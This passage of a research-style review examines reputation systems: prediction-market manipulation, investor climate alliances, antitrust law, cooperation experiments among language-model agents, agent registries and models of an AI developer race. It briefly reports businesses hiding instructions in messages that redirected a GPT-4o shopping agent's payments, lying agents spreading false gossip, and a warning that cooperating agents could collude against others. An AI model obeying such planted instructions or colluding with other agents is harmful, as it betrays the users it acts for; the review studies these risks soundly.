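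Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave manipulators a stronger motive. Ordinary traders received hints about whether a share would be worth 100 or 0, and each hint was right two times in three. Observers watched the trading and invested according to what they thought the share was worth. The manipulators knew the answer, had plenty of money and earned only the amounts that observers invested wrongly. They were able to make the prices uninformative and mislead the observers, although unaccepted offers remained informative.

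This is closer to the position of a company that could lose its chip supply. In the earlier experiments, manipulators also shared the benefits of a false price, so each preferred that someone else pay to create it, whereas a company that improves its own score keeps the whole benefit.

Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even when no one manipulates the market. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers who suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they stopped relying on accurate prices. Suspicion would also give a supplier that wants to keep a profitable customer an excuse to ignore the customer's score.

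### Questions that nobody can settle

A bet needs a question with a clear answer. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt asked how anyone would prove that a particular AI model had caused a terrorist attack, when the attackers might have used several models or relied on one for only a small part of the plan. Rönn suggested that police could find the attackers' conversations with a model on a confiscated computer, but he accepted that proving causation is difficult and expected good practice to develop over time.

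They also discussed adding a second bet on whether the company would publish enough information to settle the first. If it didn't, the first bet would be void, but suppliers would already have seen from the price of the second that the company was likely to be secretive. This works for emissions or sales figures, but it doesn't help much if nobody, including the company, knows what caused the harm.

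Traders who correctly predict a catastrophe may also be unable to collect. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 5 percent, but in four out of five cases the disaster would also bring down the market or the banking system. A yes share then pays out only 1 percent of the time, so traders pay about 1 cent for it, and the price greatly understates the risk. If the disaster would kill everyone, a yes share is worthless however likely the disaster is.

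Even survivable risks are hard to price when they are small. If the market puts a risk at 2 percent and a trader knows it is 1 percent, he can buy a "no" share for 98 cents that is worth 99 cents on average. He would earn about 1 percent in a year on average, so he would do better with a savings account that pays 4 percent. The market could pay interest on stakes, but somebody would have to fund that interest.

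Traders could bet on smaller events that tend to come before a catastrophe, such as security breaches or failed safety tests. These events happen often enough for the bets to be settled, and traders would still be alive to collect their winnings. But companies would have an incentive to avoid or hide the listed events without becoming safer in other ways.

### What investor alliances have enforced

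Investors have already tried to pass pressure down a chain. The Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006 with United Nations backing, commit investors to considering environmental, social and governance issues. Rönn writes that investors with 90 percent of the world's managed assets have signed them, mainly because of pressure from pension funds. But signing doesn't require an investor to avoid any particular company. In *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (2022), Rajna Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that signatories outside the United States held shares in better-rated companies than non-signatories did, but that American signatories did not.

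Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, promised to bring the emissions they finance down to net zero by 2050. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied loans in Europe and found that banks with such commitments had not withdrawn from polluting industries more than other banks had, and that their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

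Then the six largest American banks left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, and it closed in October 2025. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a similar alliance of asset managers in January 2025, which suspended its activities within days. Republican politicians had accused the members of boycotting oil and coal companies, and some states had withdrawn their money. Members therefore faced penalties for taking part, and the alliances did little to penalise those who left. Once a few large members had gone, the rest had less reason to expect anyone to enforce the promises.

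More specific refusals have worked better. In *Can Finance Save the World?* (2022), Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that had stopped lending to coal companies. Coal companies that had relied on these banks borrowed less and were more likely to close plants, so other lenders had not fully replaced those banks. This supports Rönn's emphasis on partners who are hard to replace. His carbon accounting company, Normative, had clients who invited an average of 19 suppliers each to report their emissions through its platform. This shows that customers can spread a reporting system, but asking a supplier for figures is much easier than dropping it.

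### Joint refusals and antitrust law

American law lets a company decide for itself whom to sell to, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). But an agreement between companies to refuse to deal with someone, known as a group boycott, can be illegal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. They kept a list of offending shops, held hearings to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined second-order free riders, the members who supplied a shop on the list. The Court ruled that this system was illegal even if the copying was wrong.

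Good intentions are not a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it indicated that a boycott is most suspect when the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. An effective governance node fits that description, so the companies best able to stop a reckless developer would also take the greatest legal risk if they agreed among themselves to do so.

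In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street under antitrust law, claiming that the three investors had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. In August 2025, a judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

Publishing a score is not itself a boycott, and TSMC could decide on its own to stop selling to low scorers. But in the earlier example, TSMC drops its customer only if it thinks ASML is at least 25% likely to enforce the rule. ASML could most easily convince TSMC by making an agreement with it, but that could make the refusal illegal. A government can remove this obstacle by granting an exemption or by requiring the refusal by law, as it does with export controls on chips, though the chain then no longer depends on reputation alone.

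### The nearest thing to a pilot

Nobody appears to have run a reputational market in which suppliers act on the scores. The closest tests cover only the forecasting. In the 2000s, Ford let employees bet on whether customers would like certain features if Ford tested them in market research. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, prices were too optimistic for features that traders rated low. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit, the same bias as in the chip example. But Ford may also have cancelled some bets instead of settling them, so the evidence is weak. Ford eventually stopped tying payouts to the research results, because settling the bets would have revealed those results to everyone in the market.

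According to Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson proposed a more public trial, with markets forecasting the share price of each listed Fortune 500 company conditional on whether its chief executive left in the next quarter. He guessed that this would cost about $1 million to set up. The markets would avoid most of the problems with settling bets, because everyone can see whether an executive has left and what the shares are worth.

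Rönn now works on a smaller part of the problem. He told Clearer Thinking that his company, Lucid Computing, is developing ways to verify where advanced AI chips are, so that countries under export controls can't obtain them secretly. A chip's location is much easier to establish than a company's future effect on human welfare, and a government already penalises those who send chips where they aren't allowed.

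## Reputation systems among AI agents

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and some already buy, sell and negotiate for their users. Reputation has produced almost complete cooperation among agents in some experiments and very little in others, even though agents can store long records and read them quickly, which might be expected to make reputation easier for them than for people.

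### Agents that learn by trial and error

The earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), Kevin McKee and colleagues used a game in which players pick apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river. Groups of people cooperated when they could recognise each other, but failed to when everyone was anonymous. Groups of artificial agents showed the same difference, and they took turns cleaning. But the researchers had built a desire for a good reputation into these agents, so the experiment didn't test whether selfish agents would learn to care about one.

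Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues studied how learning agents use reputations in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agents had to learn how to treat another agent with a given label and also agree on which behaviour deserved that label. They often settled into not cooperating. Adding some agents with a fixed, cooperative strategy helped, as did rewarding each agent for using a strategy that would do well against a copy of itself.

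Agents built on language models have already learned from human writing what a good reputation means. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a donation game. After each generation, the more successful half stayed, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over ten generations, while groups running GPT-4o did not.

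Zhu and colleagues point out that this game had a fixed number of rounds, so a selfish player had no reason to cooperate. The agents may therefore have been generous by default rather than because a good reputation was valuable. All the agents in each group also ran on the same model, whereas agents in a real market would come from several companies.

### Reputation compared with contracts and mediators

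In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2.

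The researchers then added one of five mechanisms to each game:

- Under simple reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw what their current partner had done in the last three rounds.
- Under deeper reputation, they also saw what their partner's earlier partners had done before those meetings.
- Under repeated play, they kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds.
- A mediator played on behalf of any agent that handed over its move, following a plan that everyone knew in advance.
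- A contract made agents pay each other depending on their actions.

In the repeated games, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, so δ was 0.8. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved. On this scale, 0 percent is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
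|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Simple reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Deeper reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Repeated play | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Reputation did badly even though punishment would have outweighed the gain from cheating. An agent that cheats a cooperator in this prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point. If its next three partners punished it, it would lose 1 point each time, a total of 1.95 after discounting at δ = 0.8. In the traveller's dilemma, a seller who names 4 against a partner's 5 also gains 1 point, but would lose about 5.9 over three rounds of punishment. Reputation should therefore have worked best in the traveller's dilemma, but it achieved nothing there.

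The agents seem to have been stuck in a situation where everyone refuses to cooperate, which remains an equilibrium even with a perfect record of past behavior. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when nobody had a history yet, all the models except Gemini free rode or undercut their partners in 50 to 100 percent of cases, so later partners saw mostly bad records. Tewolde and colleagues also found that agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, although this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation after the first round.

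Reputation did much better in a stag hunt, where players want to cooperate as long as they expect others to. Agents averaged 4.96 of a possible 5 points with simple reputation, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism. Simple reputation also did better than repeated play, a mediator or a contract. The record apparently reassured agents that already wanted to cooperate, but it often gave selfish agents no reason to do so.

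Contracts and mediators give agents a reason to cooperate within a single round. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, less than the 2 points for cooperating. A mediator can promise to play for anyone who accepts, cooperating if both players do and defecting if only one does, so nobody gains by refusing. In the experiment, the agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

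But the experiment also guaranteed that contracts would be paid and that mediators would keep their promises. Reputation is most useful where nobody can guarantee this, so it can still help despite its low score. The result does suggest that agents should use enforceable contracts when they can.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Cooperation then rose to 99 or 100 percent with repeated play, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2 percent without a mechanism. They could not run this simulation for reputation because they had no separate results for each pairing of models, so we don't know whether competition between models would also increase cooperation under reputation.

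### Why more history did harm

In theory, a deeper history that includes past partners' own games should help, because it lets agents distinguish someone who cheated an honest partner from someone who refused to cooperate with a known cheat. But Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. With three rounds of history in a two-player game, a simple record contains three entries for each agent. Adding the earlier partners' games, and those of their partners, raises this to seven nested entries.

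But length alone doesn't explain the pattern. Nearly two thirds of the loss came from the trust game, which has only two players. Further tests of the prisoner's dilemma varied the length of the history or the chance of another round. The deeper record produced more cooperation than the simple one in two of five settings and less in the other three.

Another possible explanation is that nobody gave the agents an assessment rule. A deeper history lets an agent excuse a justified refusal, but the agent still doesn't know whether others will excuse it. If one model follows simple standing and another follows image scoring, they will disagree about a partner who made such a refusal. They have less to disagree about when the record is simple. This explanation is untested, and the researchers leave reputation systems with explicit rules for future work.

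With a simple record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54 to 41 to 32 percent as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent. In theory, cooperation should have risen, because a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so some of the decline may be chance, but the results give little reason to think that the agents weighed the future as the equations assume.

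### Gossip in words

Zhu and colleagues' system, ALIGN, replaces the list of past actions with written judgements. After each donation game, the recipient writes a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical). Later donors can read all the messages along with their own memories.

Nine agents running the same model played with c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.99, far above 0.2, the minimum at which giving can leave the donor better off. The researchers told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely but stopped it after 36 rounds, when every pair had met once. By then, each agent had been a donor only four times, so the experiment can't show whether cooperation would last.

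| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip and a known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

The top four are the ones the researchers class as reasoning models. They never gave without gossip, gave in 69 to 100 percent of rounds with it, and almost never gave when they knew which round was last, as the theory predicts for selfish players. GPT-4o mini almost always gave when there was gossip, even when it knew which round was last, which makes it easy to exploit.

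The runs behind these averages differed widely. For Qwen3, the standard error over five runs was 24 percentage points. Cooperation was also less reliable in a version based on the prisoner's dilemma, where it ranged from 49 to 100 percent among the reasoning models and from 17 to 95 percent among the others.

Recipients gained nothing from honesty, but they usually praised donors who gave and criticised those who refused. However, one Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused to give, and one Qwen agent denounced a donor who had given.

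The researchers also tested deliberate lies by adding two agents that always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and gave less to agents that kept refusing. But there were only two liars. In a large market, an agent may have no experience with a seller, and far more of the messages may be false.

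Written gossip also produced more cooperation than a simple signal. Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 and nobody had told the agents which one meant good, a problem that Anastassacos and colleagues' agents had to solve by trial and error. Several models still cooperated less than with written gossip even when told what the signal meant. In a written message, an agent can explain why someone deserves blame, which helps agents agree on what counts as good conduct.

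### Cutting links to cheats

Donors in these games could refuse to help a cheat, but they couldn't choose whom they met. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) added that choice in a system called RepuNet. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner's reputation in a sentence, gives it a score between −1 and 1, and decides whether to keep the partner as a future contact. It can also gossip to another agent, which judges how credible the gossip is before changing its own opinion.

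Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma, an investment game, and a game based on the Californian air-conditioning programme. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives the share of cooperative decisions in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
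| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut ties with those that had bad ones, much as people did in the network experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis. Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points. In the energy game, about 90 percent of the gossip was positive, so it contained few warnings about cheats.

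In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers told half the agents to be altruistic and the other half to pursue their own gain even at others' expense. Total cooperation reached 93 percent with the reputation system, so the selfish agents must have cooperated at least 86 percent of the time, even if every altruist always did. Without the system, the total fell to 9 percent, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating too. The altruists may have helped the group settle into cooperation, as the fixed cooperators did in Anastassacos and colleagues' study.

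Ren and colleagues didn't test a version in which agents had reputations but couldn't change their links, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from agents protecting their reputations and how much from cooperators avoiding cheats. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also reached 95 percent with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the main result holds for other models.

### Why the results differ so much

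All three studies included a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, and simple reputation or gossip produced very different amounts of cooperation.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in each group | Six, mixed | One | One, with half told to be altruistic |
| What agents see | A list of recent actions | Written judgements | Their own and others' judgements |
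| Can they avoid a partner? | No | No | Yes |
| Cooperation | 41% | 17–100%, depending on the model | 93% |

Future rounds were worth far more in Zhu and colleagues' study than in Tewolde and colleagues'. In both, an agent gained 1 point by cheating a cooperator. In Zhu and colleagues' version, it could then lose 4 points in every later round at δ = 0.99, for a total loss worth 396 points. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, it could lose 1 point per round at δ = 0.8, worth at most 4 points. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with δ, especially among reasoning models, so the gap probably matters. But Tewolde and colleagues' agents cooperated less when the future was longer, so the gap can't be the whole explanation.

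Groups of copies also have an advantage over mixed groups, because copies of one model are likely to interpret the same evidence in the same way. They therefore come close to sharing a single judgement, the condition under which the leading eight rules work. Agents from different companies are more like observers who judge privately, and stern judging fails when judgements are private.

The prompts also accounted for some of the cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues' agents received a history and had to interpret it themselves. Zhu and colleagues told agents that they were far-sighted and that a public message might affect how others treated them later, and asked them to judge whether each partner was trustworthy. Ren and colleagues' prompts made agents write down a reputation and reconsider the link after every meeting. Agents cooperated more in systems that required more of these steps.

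No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. When designing a market for agents, it is safest to assume that publishing a log of past behaviour isn't enough, and that the market should also state what counts as good conduct and let agents turn down partners. Even then, a market open to agents from many companies may get results closer to 41 percent than to 93 percent.

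Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms that help AI agents cooperate could also help them collude against everyone else. Sellers' agents could use a shared record to shun any seller that cuts its prices, just as a community can use mutual aid to enforce a harmful norm.

### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for giving AI agents a public identity and reputation on Ethereum, a blockchain whose records anyone can read. Its authors, who came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase, published it in 2025. It defines three registries:

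- The identity registry gives each agent a number in the form of a token that its owner can sell. The token points to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it.
- The reputation registry lets clients rate an agent and link to a longer review, which can include proof that they paid for its work.
- The validation registry lets an agent ask someone else to check its work, for example by repeating the calculation, and records the verdict.

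Suppose a user's agent needs a document translated. It finds a translation agent in the identity registry, looks up that agent's ratings, pays for the job and leaves a rating. For expensive work, it could also require approval from a validator it trusts.

The standard stops owners from rating their own agents only when it can link the account to them, so an owner can open another account and leave praise from there. Requiring proof of payment helps less than it seems to, because an owner who hires his own agent pays himself and loses only the transaction fee. The standard therefore lets clients choose which reviewers to count, as Eva relied on the people she already trusted. A new client who knows no reviewers has to rely on someone else's list of them.

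Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour among 59 to 91 percent of reviewers in this registry. Even at the low end of that range, suspicious reviewers outnumber the others, so a plain average of all ratings mostly measures who created more accounts. These conditions are far worse than in Zhu and colleagues' test with two liars, so that test doesn't show that agents could cope with an open registry.

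### Do agents use ratings well?

Even honest ratings help only if the agents that read them choose sensibly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues let AI agents shop in a simulated online store and randomly varied the products' prices, ratings and positions on the page. Agents preferred better-rated products, as people do, but the weight they gave to ratings differed sharply between models. A product's position also affected their choices, although it was unrelated to quality.

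*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, describes a simulated market in which customers' AI agents deal with businesses' AI agents. Customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A business has little reason to build a good reputation if customers buy without comparing sellers.

The researchers also let some businesses make false claims about awards and popularity, or hide instructions in their messages that were meant to take over the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all attempts. Some smaller models paid more to businesses that made false claims, and hidden instructions could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. A hidden instruction that succeeds bypasses reputation, because the agent stops weighing the evidence. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer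 ones may be harder to fool, but dishonest sellers will also have newer models.

### Whose reputation is it?

A reputation is useful because past conduct predicts future conduct, and because whoever has the reputation wants to keep it. Both are doubtful for an AI agent that its owner can copy, retrain or rename.

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 jobs and failed at 1 percent of them. Its operator then replaces the model with a cheaper one that fails 5 percent of the time. After another 100 jobs, the overall failure rate has risen only to about 1.4 percent, so the agent still looks reliable. This resembles the hidden sale of a business name, but it's harder to detect because the blockchain records the sale of an ERC-8004 token but may not record a change to the model behind it.

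A registry could attach each record to one exact version of the model and its instructions. Customers would then know what the record described, but every update would leave the agent without a record, giving operators a reason to postpone improvements, including safety fixes. As a compromise, the registry could keep the old record, mark when the agent changed and give more weight to recent jobs. This works only if operators report changes honestly or someone can verify which model is running.

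An operator who runs ten copies of an AI agent under one name bears the whole loss when one of them cheats, unlike each of the ten bootmakers who shared a town mark. A shared record also lets customers learn faster, because each copy's behaviour is evidence about the others. But if the operator registers the copies separately, he can let one cheat and then send its customers to the other nine.

Tewolde and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own total score, which avoided the question of who cares about the future. A deployed agent may exist for only one task, with no later rounds of its own. The δ that matters is then its operator's, and a bad rating deters cheating only if it harms the operator. An operator who can register a new agent for a small fee loses little from a bad rating.

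*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers that work partly like those of aircraft. An airline can look up the history of one Boeing 747 and problems that affect all planes of that type. Similarly, an agent's identifier could lead to the agent's own record, incidents involving the same model, and whoever is responsible for the agent. A bad record could then follow an operator to his next agent, as Australia's director numbers allow for people who close one company and open another. But identifiers would also reduce privacy, and someone would have to verify operators' identities.

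ERC-8004 doesn't require such checks, or require an agent's file to name the company that trained its model. If a thousand operators run agents on one developer's model, the failures caused by a flaw in that model will be spread over a thousand records, and the developer's own reputation may not suffer.

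## Models of reputation in a race between AI developers

The companies that build the models behind these agents compete with each other, and safety work slows them down. A good reputation can make them more careful only if it is worth more than the lead they would gain by skimping on safety. The size of that gain is easiest to see in a race where reputation has no effect.

### A race without reputation

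*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level x between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability x and causes a disaster with probability 1 − x. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

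Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth x·e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when x·e/µ = 1/n, so the teams settle on a safety level of x = µ/(en), or on full safety if that figure is above 1.

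If µ is 1, the most capable team's advantage over the least capable is as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
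| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The teams take these risks even though the winner would lose everything it hoped to gain if a disaster happened. Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team takes less care over safety when it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. A public record of developers' safety work could therefore do some harm if it also revealed how advanced each developer's AI was. This may matter less in practice, because AI companies already advertise their models' test results.

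In evolutionary models, developers instead copy whichever strategy has been earning the most. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used such a model in *To regulate or not* to compare the conditions under which safe development is best for the group with those under which evolution selects it. A simplified race shows how these conditions can differ.

Two developers compete for a prize of 600. A careful developer needs three years to finish, and one that skips safety work needs two. If they finish together, they share the prize. A developer that skips safety work may fail, in which case its share of the prize is lost. The table gives each developer's average payoff per year because a developer that finishes sooner can start its next project sooner.

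| Risk from skipping safety work | Both are careful | Both skip it | Only this developer skips it | Only the rival skips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 120 | 240 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 75 | 150 | 0 |
| 75% | 100 | 37.5 | 75 | 0 |

At a risk below one third, such as 20 percent, both developers prefer the fast race, so they are not in a trap, although other people may suffer from their accidents. Between one third and two thirds, as at 50 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above two thirds, the race is a stag hunt. At 75 percent, for example, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to be careful.

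The developers in these models only compare payoffs, but people in a race also react to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Appetite for risk alone could not explain their unsafe choices, which came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. Showing developers a rival's record might therefore calm a race if the rival has been careful, but speed it up if the rival has cut corners.

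### When a bad name costs more than a delay

Now suppose that customers care about safety. A developer gains G by skipping a safety step, such as a month of testing before a release. Customers find out with probability p, and the developer then loses a share s of its profit π in every later period. It holds back if

G ≤ p·s·π·δ/(1 − δ).

This is the bootmaker's condition with a chance of discovery added. With G = 10 and π = 5, it gives the following results.

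| δ | Future profit at stake | Smallest p·s that deters the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 5 | No loss is enough |

Even at δ = 0.9, if half of all such shortcuts are discovered, a developer that is caught must permanently lose 44 percent of its profit for the penalty to deter it. At δ = 0.5, a developer would take the shortcut even if it were certain to be caught and lose every customer.

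δ is lower when the race may end soon. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models in a simulated AI race, uses a game that lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. From the fifth round on, δ is therefore at most 0.8, even for a perfectly patient player. The same chance of ending would lower a developer's δ from 0.9 to 0.72, and p·s would have to reach 0.78 to deter the shortcut. If the chance is 40 percent per period, the future profit at stake falls to 5.9 and nothing deters the shortcut.

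A race with a single winner also raises G. Suppose the winner gets 500 and the shortcut increases the developer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. This adds 50 to G, bringing it to 60, which is more than the 45 that the developer could lose at δ = 0.9. If the developer wins, its customers may have nobody else to buy from, which would make s small too. If it is careful and loses, it may have no later profit for a good reputation to protect.

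AI development may not end like this. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider the case for a definite endpoint speculative and suggest that companies may be in a permanent race to stay ahead. They also question whether the first company to build something always benefits, since later ones can learn from its research and mistakes. In a permanent race, δ could stay high and reputation could keep its value. But a developer that wrongly believes the race is nearly over will be just as hard to deter as one that is right, because developers act on what they expect.

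### Customers who rely on the media

Customers can't punish a developer for a safety shortcut they never hear about. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether journalists could solve this problem without government help. In one of the paper's examples of media pressure, Google improved a search feature after it was widely ridiculed for suggesting putting glue in pizza sauce.

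Their model has a population of AI creators and a population of users, who meet in pairs. In one version, a creator earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product and pays an extra 0.2 to make the product safe. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Users can adopt everything, refuse everything, follow a free news outlet that guesses, or pay 0.05 for an outlet that is right 90 percent of the time.

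If all users pay for the good outlet, 90 percent of them adopt a product when it is safe and 10 percent when it is unsafe. A safe creator then earns 0.16 on average and an unsafe one 0.04. The outlet's reports are worth 0.32 to a safe creator, so being safe is profitable as long as it costs less than that. If some users adopt everything without checking, at least 62.5 percent of users must follow the good outlet for safety to be worth a cost of 0.2.

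Users also have to find the outlet worth its price. With the same payoffs, a user does better to stop paying and adopt everything when more than about 88 percent of creators are safe. Creators can then exploit users who no longer check, until the good outlet becomes worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found these cycles in their simulations. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which treats trust as checking less often, reaches the related conclusion that if users trust AI companies completely, the companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

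Trust can also collapse permanently. When fewer than about 30 percent of creators are safe, a user does better to refuse everything than to pay for the good outlet. Safe creators then pay for safety but sell nothing, so they abandon safety. In one example, a population that started with 50 percent safe creators went through cycles, but one that started with 45 percent collapsed. Of the nearly 1.2 million starting points that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried, 38.6 percent ended in collapse. Small simulated populations recovered because their members occasionally tried a strategy at random.

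When strategies were evenly mixed at the start, cooperation survived if safety cost creators less than about 0.25 and the good outlet cost users less than about 0.35. At higher costs, cooperation required more accurate reporting. Both limits are a large share of the 0.4 that each side gains from a safe product, so the result looks encouraging for the media.

But creators in this model never lose a customer to a rival, so they are not in a race. If safety work also delayed a product and cost its creator another 0.15 in sales, the total cost of 0.35 would exceed the 0.32 that good reporting is worth. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that they count only harm to the product's user. They leave out biased outlets and users who hear conflicting reports.

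### Commentators and regulators with their own reputations

The good outlet in that model always investigates. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) asked when commentators would want to investigate. The four populations in their model are users, developers, regulators and commentators. A commentator gains a reputational reward b for a correct recommendation and loses 1 for a wrong one. Commentators who investigate are always correct, while those who guess are correct half the time.

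If all users follow the recommendations, a commentator who investigates earns the reward b minus the cost of investigating, and one who guesses earns (b − 1)/2 on average. Investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than (b + 1)/2. Any positive reward is enough when the cost is 0.5, but the reward must be above 9 when the cost is 5. Journalism that exposes unsafe developers thus depends on a second reputation system, in which readers can tell good reporting from guesswork.

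In the model, a developer earns 4 when users adopt its product, pays 0.5 to make the product safe, and pays a fine of 1.5 if users adopt an unsafe product and a regulator catches it.

| | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators investigate | 3.5 | 0 |
| Commentators guess, no effective regulator | 1.5 | 2 |
| Commentators guess, effective regulator | 1.5 | 1.25 |

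Good reporting gives developers a strong reason to be safe even if nobody regulates them. Balabanova and colleagues found that factual reporting about developers could replace formal regulation, but that regulators then stopped making an effort, which leaves no safeguard if the reporting later gets worse. If unsafe AI harms its users, there is also a stable situation in which nobody investigates, regulates, builds safe products or adopts any.

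Balabanova and colleagues also had language models, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play all four roles. When the reputational reward was high enough, the commentators investigated. Most regulators cut corners. But each game lasted one round, and the agents' reputations were just numbers in their instructions. The experiment therefore tested whether the agents responded to a stated reward, which is much easier than building a reputation or deciding whom to trust.

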